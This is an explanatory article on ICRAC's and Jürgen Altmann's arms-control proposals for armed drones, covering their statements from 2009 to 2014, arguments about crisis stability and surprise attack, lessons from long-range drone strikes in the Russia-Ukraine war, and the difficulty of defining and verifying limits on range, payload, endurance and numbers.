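# ICRAC and Jürgen Altmann's proposals to limit the range and payload of armed drones

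## What did ICRAC and Jürgen Altmann propose?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental organisation of researchers who want international limits on military robots. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. They called on governments to discuss a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, as well as limits on remotely controlled armed vehicles, in particular on their range and the weapons they carry. The ban became the subject of United Nations talks, but the limits attracted far less attention. Altmann worked out how a treaty could include these limits.

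An uninhabited vehicle operates in air, land, sea or space with no human operator on board. Altmann prefers "uninhabited" to "unmanned", the term most military writers use. A drone is an uninhabited aircraft. An armed uninhabited vehicle is a remotely controlled weapon if a human at a distance decides on every attack. ICRAC's members also describe such weapons as "tele-operated" or as having a "man in the loop". An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. An outside observer may not be able to tell the two apart. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, pointed out that two systems with the same engines, sensors and armament may have very different capacities depending on their programming. Sharkey made a similar point to the journalist Gibson (2010), saying that South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot was capable of autonomy but that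 the public had no idea whether a human was in the loop.

A drone's endurance is the time it can operate before refuelling, its range is the distance it can travel, and its payload is the mass it can carry, including weapons. A drone that cruises at 150 kilometres per hour and has fuel for 20 hours has a range of 3,000 kilometres, though operators can only send it about half that far if they want it back. They could also use the same fuel to keep it circling over one town for most of a day. Carrying more payload usually means carrying less fuel, which reduces range and endurance, but a limit on one of the three is not a limit on the others.

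### Sheffield, September 2009

Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that the founders had read each other's papers and found that they shared concerns about armed robots. One of the four joined the Sheffield meeting electronically. A Moral Machines blog post from that autumn, *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009), reports that the meeting lasted two days and that the new committee feared the principle of keeping a "man in the loop" would erode.

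Remotely controlled attack was already routine by then. The United States had used its armed Predator drone in Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan and northern Africa, and Sparrow noted that an operator could fly an entire combat tour without leaving Nevada. In the US Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, General Deptula said that overseas combat missions by high- and medium-altitude drones had grown by more than 600 percent in six years. He explained that these aircraft could stay in position or manoeuvre over large areas for a long time, which a person on board would limit. ICRAC's members would soon want to restrict this endurance.

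Autonomous attack was still at the planning stage in May 2009, when the US Air Force set out its plans for uninhabited aircraft up to 2047. Its planners expected humans to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. They also expected advances in artificial intelligence to let machines make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. But they wrote that political and military leaders would have to resolve the legal and ethical questions before machines could be permitted to make lethal decisions, and they wanted those questions debated in the near term.

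The Air Force and its critics agreed that autonomous weapons should be debated, but ICRAC's founders complained that governments were not debating them with each other. Altmann and colleagues wrote that these weapons had appeared in all the US roadmaps since the early 2000s, yet states had held no international discussion of the ethical, humanitarian and human rights issues.

### Altmann and preventive arms control

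Altmann brought the arms-control experience. In a 2010 interview, *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, he described 25 years of physics research for disarmament. Part of it concerned automatic sensors for verification, which means checking that parties comply with a treaty, and the rest concerned new military technologies and their possible effects on international security. Around 2000 he studied military uses of microsystems and first encountered the problem of military robots, mostly small and very small ones. He then did a larger study of nanotechnology, which covered uninhabited vehicles of every size. In 2009 he obtained a grant from the German Foundation for Peace Research for an 18-month project on armed uninhabited systems, their likely development over twenty years, and the options for limiting them.

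Altmann's method is preventive arms control, which means limiting or banning a military technology before armed forces have widely deployed it. In *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2017) divided a weapon's life into research, development, testing, acquisition, use, modernisation and retirement. Preventive limits take effect before acquisition. His precedents include the nuclear test bans, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Most of these treaties forbid development and testing as well as use.

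The method is based on what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. No authority above states guarantees their safety, so each one arms itself, which increases the threat to the others until everyone is less secure. Mutual limits are one way to escape the dilemma, but they are hard to reconcile with the task of armed forces, which is to win if war comes anyway. Military secrecy also hinders the inspections that would make the limits credible.

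Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, broke the procedure into four steps. Researchers analyse the technology, then how armed forces would use it. They assess both against a set of criteria, and finally they devise possible limits and ways to verify them. The criteria, for which he cited a 2001 paper by G. Neuneck and C. Mölling, fall into three groups:

- **Arms control and international law.** Would the technology endanger existing or intended treaties, break humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war), or be useful for weapons of mass destruction?
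- **Military stability.** Would it put states under pressure to attack first or react in haste, start a technological arms race, or spread to more countries?
- **People, environment and society.** Would it endanger humans, the environment, political life or infrastructure, mostly in peacetime?

In general, military stability means that neither side can expect to succeed by starting a war. In a crisis, stability depends on whether one side could mount a surprise attack that leaves the other unable to defend itself. A side that fears such an attack has a reason to strike first, and if both sides reason this way, the situation is highly unstable.

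Altmann's nanotechnology report applies the procedure to metal-free firearms, among other possibilities. Metal detectors and X-ray machines would miss such guns, which would make them useful to terrorists and make agreements on small arms harder to verify. Altmann found no obvious military advantage and could think of no civilian use. He therefore recommended a complete ban, with inspectors checking weapons by eye at military sites and factories. If there were an urgent reason to build them, he proposed requiring manufacturers to include metal patterns that show up on detectors.

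Few cases are that easy, and Altmann conceded that "a certain arbitrariness" is unavoidable when an analyst scores a technology as good, neutral or bad under each criterion. Positive uses matter mainly when limits are being designed.

Altmann also assessed armed robots unfavourably in the same report, and his preferred remedy was a general prohibition on reusable, mobile armed systems without a crew. He chose the words "without crew" to include remotely controlled weapons, because their owners could later switch them to autonomous operation quite easily and in secret. The ban would have required the United States to stop arming its Predators with Hellfire missiles. Failing such a ban, he wanted a human to keep the decision to release a weapon. He proposed the ban four years before Sheffield, and it went further than anything ICRAC then asked for. In 2013, Altmann and colleagues wrote that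 he still considered a complete ban on new armed uninhabited vehicles conceivable, but perhaps unlikely in the short to medium term, and that if states could not agree on one, the goal should be to regulate the remotely controlled vehicles.

### The founding statement

ICRAC's *Mission Statement* of September 2009 is short. The founders urged the international community to begin discussing an arms control regime for military robots, and proposed five subjects for that discussion:

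1. the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
2. a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems;
3. limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and on deploying them in postures that threaten other states;
4. a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
5. a prohibition on developing, deploying and using robot space weapons.

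Read strictly, this is a call for talks, and even the ban on autonomous weapons is only a proposed topic for them. But the founders also stated outright that machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people.

The third point covers range, weapons and posture in one sentence. Sparrow had proposed limits on all three in an article that spring, but ranked them by preference. His first choice was to restrict the range of robotic weapons and the length of their missions, to make it harder for a state to keep them loitering just outside a rival's borders. If states would not accept that, he argued, they should agree not to deploy armed systems within a certain distance of other countries in peacetime. At the very least, they should limit the destructive capacity of the weapons on long-range systems. In its statement, ICRAC demanded all three kinds of limit together and left out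 mission length.

The founders' statement contains no figure for range or weapons load, no definition of a threatening posture, and no existing treaty as a model. In the 2010 interview, Altmann said ICRAC still wanted to develop concrete proposals based on the statement and hoped that some states would take the initiative. He expected the limits to raise problems of definition, which he thought states could settle once they saw limits as being in their own interest. He said there had been few reactions from governments so far, but conference organisers, some of them military, were regularly inviting ICRAC's members to speak.

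### The Berlin Statement

The next step was a workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. Its funder, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, wrote in *Arms Control for Robots* that the organisers planned to invite most of the researchers who had written on the ethics, law or security of uninhabited vehicles. They also wanted some people from military research and planning, the Red Cross, a few politicians or their staff, and a few representatives of non-governmental organisations.

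The participants adopted a longer statement by majority vote, and 21 of them signed it by name, including all four founders. Others disagreed, both about details of the text and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy. Some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. ICRAC published the signatories' names but no vote count and no account of the objections, so it is hard to judge how divided the room was. (ICRAC dates the endorsement to October 2010, but the text was out earlier: Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) appeared on 25 September with an excerpt.)

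The Berlin text also opens with a call for discussion, but its signatories went on to set out what a regime should contain. They wanted it to prohibit armed autonomous weapons, robotic space weapons, and the arming of new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems with nuclear weapons. The word "new" makes a difference, since nuclear-armed ballistic and cruise missiles have always flown without a crew. For remotely controlled weapons they wanted restrictions on:

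- range and payload;
- the number that any state fields, by class and capability;
- endurance;
- the development, acquisition and deployment of armed systems below a minimum size.

This list goes well beyond the 2009 wording. It replaces "weapons carried" with payload, which also includes cameras and other equipment, and it restores endurance. The limit on numbers is new. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which Altmann would later use as his main precedent, also limited numbers, for five classes of weapons. The item on very small systems matches Altmann's 2005 recommendation to ban nearly all mobile systems smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. The list omits threatening postures, although the signatories did declare that the absence of a crew gives nobody a right to violate another state's sovereignty. It still gives no figures, not even for the minimum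 size.

The signatories were more explicit about autonomy than the founders had been. They opposed letting machines decide to kill, injure or incapacitate people, to start combat between military units, or to start a war. They wanted at least one human to be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. They accepted that negotiators might make exceptions, for instance where automation in weapons had long been customary. They welcomed the possibility that the principle would make armed robots less effective in combat, particularly against each other.

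### The 2014 mission statement

In May 2014, representatives of 87 countries met in Geneva for the first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) announced that the committee had achieved the first part of its founding mission. He reproduced only two of the five points, the threshold of conflict and the prohibition on autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks were about autonomous weapons, so the call to discuss limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems remained unanswered.

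Two months later ICRAC changed its mission statement. Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC's new mission statement*, presented the new version as an update now that states had heard the 2009 call. In it, ICRAC demanded a legally binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". For remotely controlled systems, ICRAC asked only that states begin deliberations on "limitations, regulation and transparency". The new version no longer mentions the range and weapons of these systems, or the numbers, endurance and minimum size from the Berlin list.

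| Subject | ICRAC founders, September 2009 | Berlin signatories, September 2010 | ICRAC, July 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Discussion of a prohibition | Prohibition within an arms control regime | Legally binding treaty banning them |
| Remotely controlled weapons | Discussion of limits on range, weapons and threatening deployment | Restrictions on range, payload, numbers, endurance and very small armed systems | Discussion of "limitations, regulation and transparency" |
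| Nuclear weapons on uninhabited vehicles | Discussion of a ban | Prohibition for new kinds of system | Discussion of a ban on new kinds of delivery system |
| Robotic space weapons | Discussion of a prohibition | Prohibition | Discussion of a prohibition |

Sauer gave no reason for the looser wording on remote control. By then ICRAC was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty on fully autonomous weapons, and the committee was probably concentrating on the demand that governments had taken up. It did not formally withdraw its older demand. In May 2026 the "About" page of ICRAC's website still had the 2009 text as the mission statement, including the line on range and weapons.

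## Why limit drones that a human still controls?

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the Predator, because a human decides on each of its attacks. Limits on such aircraft need separate reasons, and the most familiar is that people may kill more readily when they see their targets on a screen from thousands of miles away. Sparrow based his case for arms control on the risk of war instead, because he found the argument about distance too weak to justify it. Gunners on a battleship miles offshore, or the crew of a B-52 bombing a whole area, also have hardly any contact with the people they kill, and states that accept those methods can't object to drones because of distance alone.

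### Waiting at the border

Sparrow's argument starts from the fact that drones carry no crew. Their operators work in shifts on the ground, so only fuel and maintenance limit how long a drone can stay up, and in 2009 American researchers were already working on refuelling drones in flight. With enough range and endurance, a state could keep an armed force permanently just outside a rival's airspace or territorial waters. If that force attacked, the rival would have very little time to work out what was happening and respond. Its government would therefore be under pressure to mobilise on weak evidence, and might start a war by mistake. The rival might also send its own drones to shadow the force, and each extra encounter would increase the risk of an accident leading to fighting.

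Altmann ranked three remedies for this problem. His first choice was to limit range and mission length, which would prevent the waiting, but he expected resistance because long range and endurance are much of what armed forces want from drones. His second was to keep armed systems away from other countries in peacetime. At a minimum, he wanted to limit the destructive capacity of long-range systems so that no country becomes too vulnerable to a pre-emptive strike.

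In a hypothetical example, a drone with 20 hours' endurance flies at 200 km/h from a base 300 km behind the border. The round trip takes 3 hours, which leaves about 17 hours for waiting near the border. If the drone waits 20 km away, it can reach the border in 6 minutes.

| Rule | Waiting time per flight | Time needed to reach the border | Reach beyond the border, one way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
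| No limit (20 hours' endurance) | 17 hours | 6 minutes | 3,700 km |
| Endurance capped at 4 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 500 km |
| No peacetime flights within 200 km of the border | 19 hours, farther back | 1 hour | 3,700 km |
| Smaller payload only | 17 hours | 6 minutes | 3,700 km |

The endurance cap does the most to stop drones from waiting at the border. To keep one there around the clock, the state would need 24 flights a day instead of one or two. But if it moved the base to 50 km behind the border, the same 4-hour drone could wait for three and a half hours. A range cap has a similar effect but favours slow aircraft, since a drone with a range of 800 km can fly for 4 hours at 200 km/h or 8 hours at 100 km/h. That is a good reason to limit endurance separately, as the Berlin signatories proposed.

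Only the exclusion zone changes the 6 minutes, so Sparrow's fallback deals with warning time more directly than the limits he preferred. It is also the easiest rule to break, because a government can send its drones into the zone within an hour of deciding to, whereas a state that has never built long-endurance drones can't produce a fleet of them during a crisis. The payload limit changes none of the times and reduces only the damage each drone can do.

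One-way attacks are the biggest gap in a range limit. If the limit lets a drone fly 400 km from its base and return, the same drone can hit a target 800 km away when it doesn't have to come back.

Six minutes is not especially short, since a jet at 900 km/h would cover the same 20 km in 80 seconds. Sparrow's argument therefore depends more on persistence than on speed. An air force would struggle to keep crewed bombers just outside a rival's airspace every hour of the year, but might manage it with drones.

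### Surprise attack, false alarms and easier wars

Altmann described in more detail how a war could start by accident. Two states in a crisis might have fleets of armed drones flying close to each other. Because a co-ordinated first attack could destroy many of the opponent's aircraft, both sides would be on high alert, and either might start shooting at any sign of attack. If the sign was false, the other side would then be responding to a real attack. Altmann thought the danger would be greatest if both fleets were autonomous, but human operators with a few minutes to decide would face much the same pressure.

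There is little evidence on how real crises of this kind would go. A 2024 article in War on the Rocks recommended that the United States and China define possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems, which is close to Sparrow's fallback. But it also reported that scenario exercises suggested such confidence-building measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, and that uncrewed systems could then be stabilising. One plausible reason is that a government that loses a drone has no pilot to avenge. If so, the absence of a crew makes an incident more likely but a violent response less likely, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

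Altmann also feared deliberate surprise attacks. Some drones could fly deep into a country with little chance of detection and strike precisely, and commanders would send them on missions too dangerous for a crew. He expected the worst instability if swarms of small, precise drones with conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. A state that might lose its nuclear weapons on the ground has a reason to use them early.

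Armed drones can be dangerous even with small payloads. In *Preventive Arms Control for Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, a TU Dortmund project that ran from 2019 to 2021, Altmann and Mathias Pilch started from the premise that such weapons could do militarily significant damage through high precision, by hitting vulnerable parts such as antennas and sensors, or by attacking in swarms. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*, analysts at the Chinese army's newspaper wrote in 2021 about using drone swarms to attack mobile missile launchers and nuclear infrastructure pre-emptively. Other Chinese academics doubted that drones would be effective against launchers in remote places.

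Both men also argued that drones make war easier to choose, because a government risks less politically when it expects few casualties of its own. Sparrow suspected that US officials wanted robotic weapons partly because they thought the public had a low tolerance for casualties. He called the prospect of war without casualties an illusion, but a government that believes in it can still go to war on that basis. This may be the most serious of the arguments, but it gives little support to a range limit, because a drone with a range of 200 km removes the risk to a pilot as fully as one with a range of 2,000 km. At most, a short range would force a state to put its ground crews and launch sites closer to the fighting.

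### Long-range drones in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine has since built armed drones with very long ranges, but it uses them differently from how Sparrow imagined. In December 2022 its forces struck the Engels bomber base from about 650 km away. Ukrinform called this the record for the first year of the full-scale war in *Drones have range of 1,750 kilometers*. In July 2026 around seven drones flew more than 2,500 km to a refinery in Omsk, Siberia. That September the journalist Howard Altman reported a hit on an energy plant in the Russian Arctic, 1,700 miles (about 2,700 km) from the border, in *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever* (2026).

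The drones that reached Omsk were a new version of the FP-1, a propeller aircraft built for one-way attack. Its designer puts its range at 3,400 km, more than three times that of the original (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *A $50k Ukrainian drone just hit a refinery 2,500 km inside Russia*). Early FP-1s carried a 60 kg warhead, and a later version carries 105 kg. Crews told a Ukrainian broadcaster that the older Liutyi drone flies 1,500 to 1,700 km with 50 to 70 kg (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s military intelligence fields drones able to fly 3,500 km*).

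These loads are small compared with those of Predator-class drones. Such drones can carry up to a few tons, according to *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), by the German arms-control researchers at CNTR. A payload limit would have to be below about 50 kg to stop the Liutyi, and an attacker could make up for smaller payloads by sending more aircraft. Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptors had shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types in a single month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026).

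Range is also a poor guide to warning time. At the 200 km/h used in the example above, a flight to Omsk would take more than twelve hours. Michael Bohnert, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians had probably tracked the July drones for several hours. They reportedly sent up a radar plane and a stealth fighter to find the drones, which still got through, apparently because they flew so low that radar operators couldn't distinguish them from the ground. This supports Altmann's claim that drones can penetrate deeply, but it is nearly the reverse of Sparrow's scenario, in which the danger comes from weapons that are already close.

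The armed drones that do loiter for a day or more have done badly in this war. CNTR describes them as slow, easy to see on radar and easy to shoot down. It reports that after some early successes they no longer play a role, especially on the Ukrainian side. So a state that kept a fleet of Predators outside a well-defended border could lose much of it soon after fighting began. This weakens the loitering argument but doesn't refute it, because Sparrow was worried about the minutes before anyone is sure that a war has started, and in peacetime the rival can't simply shoot down aircraft in international airspace.

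### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases in an operation called Spider's Web. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* that Ukraine had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from cargo trucks parked near the bases, two of which were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Operators launched the drones remotely, but CSIS also reported that image recognition helped the drones find and strike their targets, so the attack did not rely on remote control alone.

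Ukraine said it had attacked 41 targets, but the confirmed damage was smaller. In *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, Liang (2025) put the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four Tu-22M3 intermediate-range bombers and a cargo plane. Even so, cheap drones with small conventional warheads had destroyed about a tenth of the roughly 65 bombers that Russia assigns to strategic nuclear missions, very close to what Altmann had warned about.

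The attack is also the best available example of how to get round a range cap. Small drones of this kind typically fly about 10 km, so any limit aimed at long-range aircraft would permit them, and trucks carried them close to their targets. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) reports that Russian commanders had moved some of the bombers to Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north because Ukrainian long-range drones had repeatedly hit Engels. The short-range drones then attacked the bombers at their new bases. A range cap would have helped protect Engels, but it would not have prevented the attack on Belaya.

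It would still have made the attacker's job harder. Spider's Web took a year and a half to prepare and needed agents, trucks and luck, so a state can't easily repeat it every night. Russia could also have protected the bombers without a treaty. Starchak noted that New START, the last US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, allowed hangars as long as they didn't hinder monitoring, but Russia had not built any.

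Altmann's prediction about what would follow looks weaker. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, the 2024 nuclear doctrine lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or unmanned vehicles that cross its border. The June drones took off inside Russia, so that condition did not apply, but CSIS judged that the attack met another, which covers disabling infrastructure that nuclear forces need to respond. Moscow's public reaction was still muted. Starchak concluded from this that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war.

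The raid is a limited test of Altmann's argument, which is about a similar attack by one nuclear power on another in a crisis that has not yet become a war. Such an attack would be far more dangerous. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow. The two countries had been at war for years, and Russia was using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles. Most of Russia's deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not attack. The raid may also have slower effects. Starchak warned that Russia could make up for its losses by strengthening other parts of its nuclear arsenal without monitoring, and New START expired in February 2026.

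In 2009 Sparrow doubted that the United States would negotiate while it was so far ahead, but thought it might change its mind once others could threaten its territory with drones. That threat now worries American officers. In an interview for the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (2026), an official at US Strategic Command used those words to describe the raid. But the article is about defending American nuclear forces against drones, whereas Sparrow hoped the threat would lead to negotiations.

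### What limits would cost

Long endurance has humane uses. An operator who can watch a house for ten hours has a better chance of noticing children in it than a pilot who passes once at high speed. Sparrow accepted that real-time surveillance allows more discriminating attacks, and the German parliament's technology-assessment office, TAB, counts longer missions, better reconnaissance and less risk to soldiers among the advantages of uncrewed systems. Altmann granted that drones can direct their attacks better than artillery or aerial bombing. He replied that American drones had often killed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, and that soldiers on the ground can check an identity or make an arrest, which no aircraft can do. That is a fair point about policing a village, but where the realistic alternative is a bomb from a jet, an endurance cap could cost civilian lives. (The benefit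 belongs mainly to reusable drones that circle and watch, which are the ones an endurance cap would restrict most.)

Sparrow argued that all such advantages are real for each state, but that every state may still end up worse off when all states pursue them. He called the wish to protect one's own soldiers morally admirable. But a treaty asks a government to give up protection for particular soldiers now in return for a lower chance of some future war.

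A range limit is hardest to justify for a weaker country under attack. Ukrainian long-range strikes in November 2026 affected around 60 percent of Russia's oil-refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Ukraine’s Deep Strikes Grow in Scale and Scope* (2026), wrote that Kyiv was turning Russia's vast size into a liability. Ukraine does this with drones whose basic version costs about $50,000, a tenth of the price of its FP-5 cruise missile. CNTR sees this low price as a major proliferation problem because it gives many states a weapon that works like a cruise missile.

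A mutual cap would have restrained Russia as well, which launched 472 drones at Ukraine on the night before Spider's Web. But Russia also has strategic bombers and an arsenal of cruise and ballistic missiles. If a treaty limited only drones, Ukraine would lose its main way of striking distant targets, while Russia could still use those other weapons.

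## How would the limits be defined, counted and checked?

The negotiators' definition of a drone would determine whether a treaty restricts Ukraine's drones but leaves Russia its missiles. In his 2013 scheme, Altmann counted an uninhabited vehicle as armed if it carries a weapon or acts as one. Taken literally, this definition includes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and torpedoes, which the US Department of Defense excludes from its own.

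Altmann then exempted most of these weapons. His first choice was a ban on all new armed uninhabited vehicles. To get a quick agreement, he would have let states keep the kinds they had already widely deployed by a cut-off year, possibly 2000. Cruise missiles would have qualified, but long-range propeller drones like Ukraine's probably would not have. He also wanted to abolish long-range missiles, but later.

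Under the ban, inspectors would examine unarmed drones up close to confirm that they had no bomb bays or mounting points for weapons. They would also check that nobody was testing or practising weapons release. The United States, Britain, Israel and Iran would have had to scrap aircraft they had only recently introduced. Altmann expected them to refuse for the time being, and Russia and China to keep the option open as a result. Most of his scheme is therefore a fallback, which ICRAC summarised as limits in other regions of the world similar to those of the CFE Treaty.

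### The CFE Treaty as a model

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. Each alliance accepted the same ceilings on battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft (6,800 per alliance) and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. States declared exact numbers of weapons and let the other side's inspectors count them. For example, Turkey's declared artillery fell from 3,208 pieces to 2,807 in a year, according to the UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2017). Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 weapons, although some estimates are nearer 50,000.

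The negotiators tried to prevent a large surprise attack without limiting the range of any weapon. They divided Europe into four zones centred on Germany and set different limits on the number of weapons in each. ICRAC later wanted range limits for the same purpose.

The treaty defines a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons. It doesn't mention a crew or a minimum mass. Altmann wrote that the negotiators deliberately left out the crew with future uninhabited vehicles in mind. A 5 kg fixed-wing drone with a small bomb would therefore count as one combat aircraft, and a state at its ceiling would have to scrap a jet to add such a drone.

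The definitions for ground vehicles do have minimums. A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and a heavy armament combat vehicle at least 6 tonnes, and both carry a gun of at least 75 mm calibre. A 5-tonne robot with the same gun would meet neither definition, so a state could build any number of them. Altmann wanted new categories to cover at least light vehicles with a cannon, and perhaps those with a heavy machine gun.

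Mützenich and Bieger (2014) reported that Altmann and the researcher Wolfgang Richter read the treaty as covering drones, while the previous German government did not. Mützenich and Bieger found Altmann's reading more convincing, because the negotiators had mentioned people on board in other definitions and so had probably left them out of this one on purpose. States never had to settle the question in practice, because the United States and Britain kept their armed drones outside the treaty area and Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007.

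### National ceilings and mass classes

Altmann proposed national ceilings on armed drones outside Europe, set either worldwide or by region. A global military power would have to respect several regional ceilings at once. Where possible, crewed and uncrewed aircraft would share one ceiling, so that an air force buying drones would have to give up jets. He wanted to start with aircraft because they were the most advanced and threatening.

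Altmann expected states to object to counting a small drone as a whole combat aircraft, so he suggested sub-classes based on empty mass, the mass of the vehicle without fuel or weapons. For comparison, he put the empty mass of traditional combat aircraft at 10 to 20 tonnes.

| Kind of vehicle | Altmann's fallback proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Armed fixed-wing drones | National ceilings, with possible sub-classes divided at 100 and 1,000 kg |
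| Armed helicopter drones | National ceilings, with possible sub-classes divided at 50 and 500 kg |
| Armed ground vehicles | National ceilings, with possible sub-classes divided at 100 and 1,000 kg |
| Armed airships and paragliders | Separate low ceilings, perhaps zero for airships |
| Anything smaller than 0.2–0.5 m | A ban, armed or not, with narrow civilian exceptions |
| Nuclear-armed vehicles | No new kinds, and no uncrewed bombers |
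| Space weapons | A complete ban |
| Armed boats | Informal restraint for now |
| Armed underwater vehicles | Left to a future agreement on navies |

Altmann proposed banning the smallest vehicles because an owner could arm a tiny drone without anyone noticing, but today the ban would outlaw many of the camera drones on sale.

Cheap mass production creates a similar problem for the ceilings. Altmann foresaw that states would ask for thousands or tens of thousands of light drones. He argued that large numbers create new possibilities for surprise attack, and that the ceiling for light drones should be no more than a few times the ceiling for full-size aircraft. Ukraine reported shooting down 33,000 Russian drones in one month, almost five times the number of aircraft the CFE Treaty allowed a whole alliance. Altmann proposed limiting holdings but not production, so a country that can build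 drones at that rate could exceed its ceiling within weeks. A peacetime ceiling could still limit what a state can launch on the first day of a war.

### Why range, payload and endurance come later

ICRAC's statements put range first among the limits on remotely controlled weapons, while Altmann's scheme starts with numbers and mass. He wrote that payload, maximum range and endurance might "at some point" be used to define finer categories, but are "less clearly defined and less easily verifiable". He did not explain why, but basic aeronautics accounts for much of the difficulty.

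For a propeller aircraft, a standard approximation is:

range = K × ln(take-off mass ÷ landing mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and K is a distance that depends on how efficient the engine, propeller and wings are. Suppose a drone has an empty mass of 600 kg, can take off at up to 1,000 kg, and has a K of 10,000 km. Its owner can divide the remaining 400 kg between fuel and weapons if the tanks and mounting points are big enough.

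| Load | One-way range | Distance from which it can return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 kg of fuel, 100 kg of weapons | about 3,600 km | about 1,800 km |
| 100 kg of fuel, 300 kg of weapons | about 1,050 km | about 530 km |

A drone's range depends on its load, its speed and altitude, and whether it must come back, so a treaty that limits range would have to specify each of these. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary export-control arrangement, specifies some of them by defining range as the one-way distance a drone can fly on its most fuel-efficient flight profile. Even with that definition, an inspector could not check the range by weighing the empty drone, because a drone that weighs 600 kg empty can have different ranges depending on how it is loaded and flown. The inspector would also need the other side's engine data or a test flight.

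Software makes range limits harder to enforce. If a drone can only fly as far as its radio link reaches, its owner can extend its range by fitting a satellite link or programming a route in advance. An owner can also delete a distance limit written into the software after inspectors leave.

Endurance is clear enough to write into law, and governments use it in export controls. According to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), the United States raised its threshold for national-security controls on drones from 30 minutes to three hours that August. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) reports that the rules China introduced on 18 November also have a three-hour threshold. Under those rules, drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than three hours, and can cope with strong gusts, go through a simpler procedure.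 An exporter applies to its own government, which can refuse permission if the specifications are missing, whereas a treaty inspector has to establish the endurance of a rival's military aircraft.

Mass is much easier to check, and Altmann noted that it puts a rough limit on payload, but it is a poor guide to range. The FP-1 drones that reached Omsk are far lighter than a fighter jet. A state could fill every one of Altmann's mass classes with long-range drones and still comply.

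### What inspectors would do

Under Altmann's scheme, each state would declare its types of armed drone and how many it keeps at each site. Satellites and agreed overflights with cameras would help others check the declarations, but he relied mainly on inspections. Inspectors would visit testing and training sites as well as bases. They would bring what CFE inspectors carried, such as binoculars, cameras and tape measures, and if the treaty used mass classes they would also bring portable scales. (Checking that a human had decided on an attack would require a separate system of recorded data.)

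Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, doubted that inspections like these could work. Owners can sometimes remove or replace a drone's weapons and software, so an inspector sees only its configuration that day. A high payload used to suggest a military purpose, but manufacturers now build civilian drones to carry cargo and scientific equipment. A state could therefore disguise military drones as civilian ones. More thorough examinations might expose this, but states want their weapons to remain "black boxes" to outsiders, and inspectors could not take apart thousands of aircraft.

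Altmann wanted states to declare unarmed military drones as well as armed ones, and to open the sites where they keep unarmed drones that resemble armed ones. He also proposed challenge inspections, which a state could demand at places it suspects, including non-military sites. These measures would probably work for drones the size of a Reaper, which need airfields and which few organisations own, but they would be much less effective for small drones. Metis Studies' *Uncrewed systems* (2022) noted that both sides in Ukraine were using commercially bought quadcopters to find targets for artillery. Inspecting a warehouse would not show whether its quadcopters were meant for farming or for military use. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (2026), Altmann called dual use a significant challenge that would require "difficult trade-offs".

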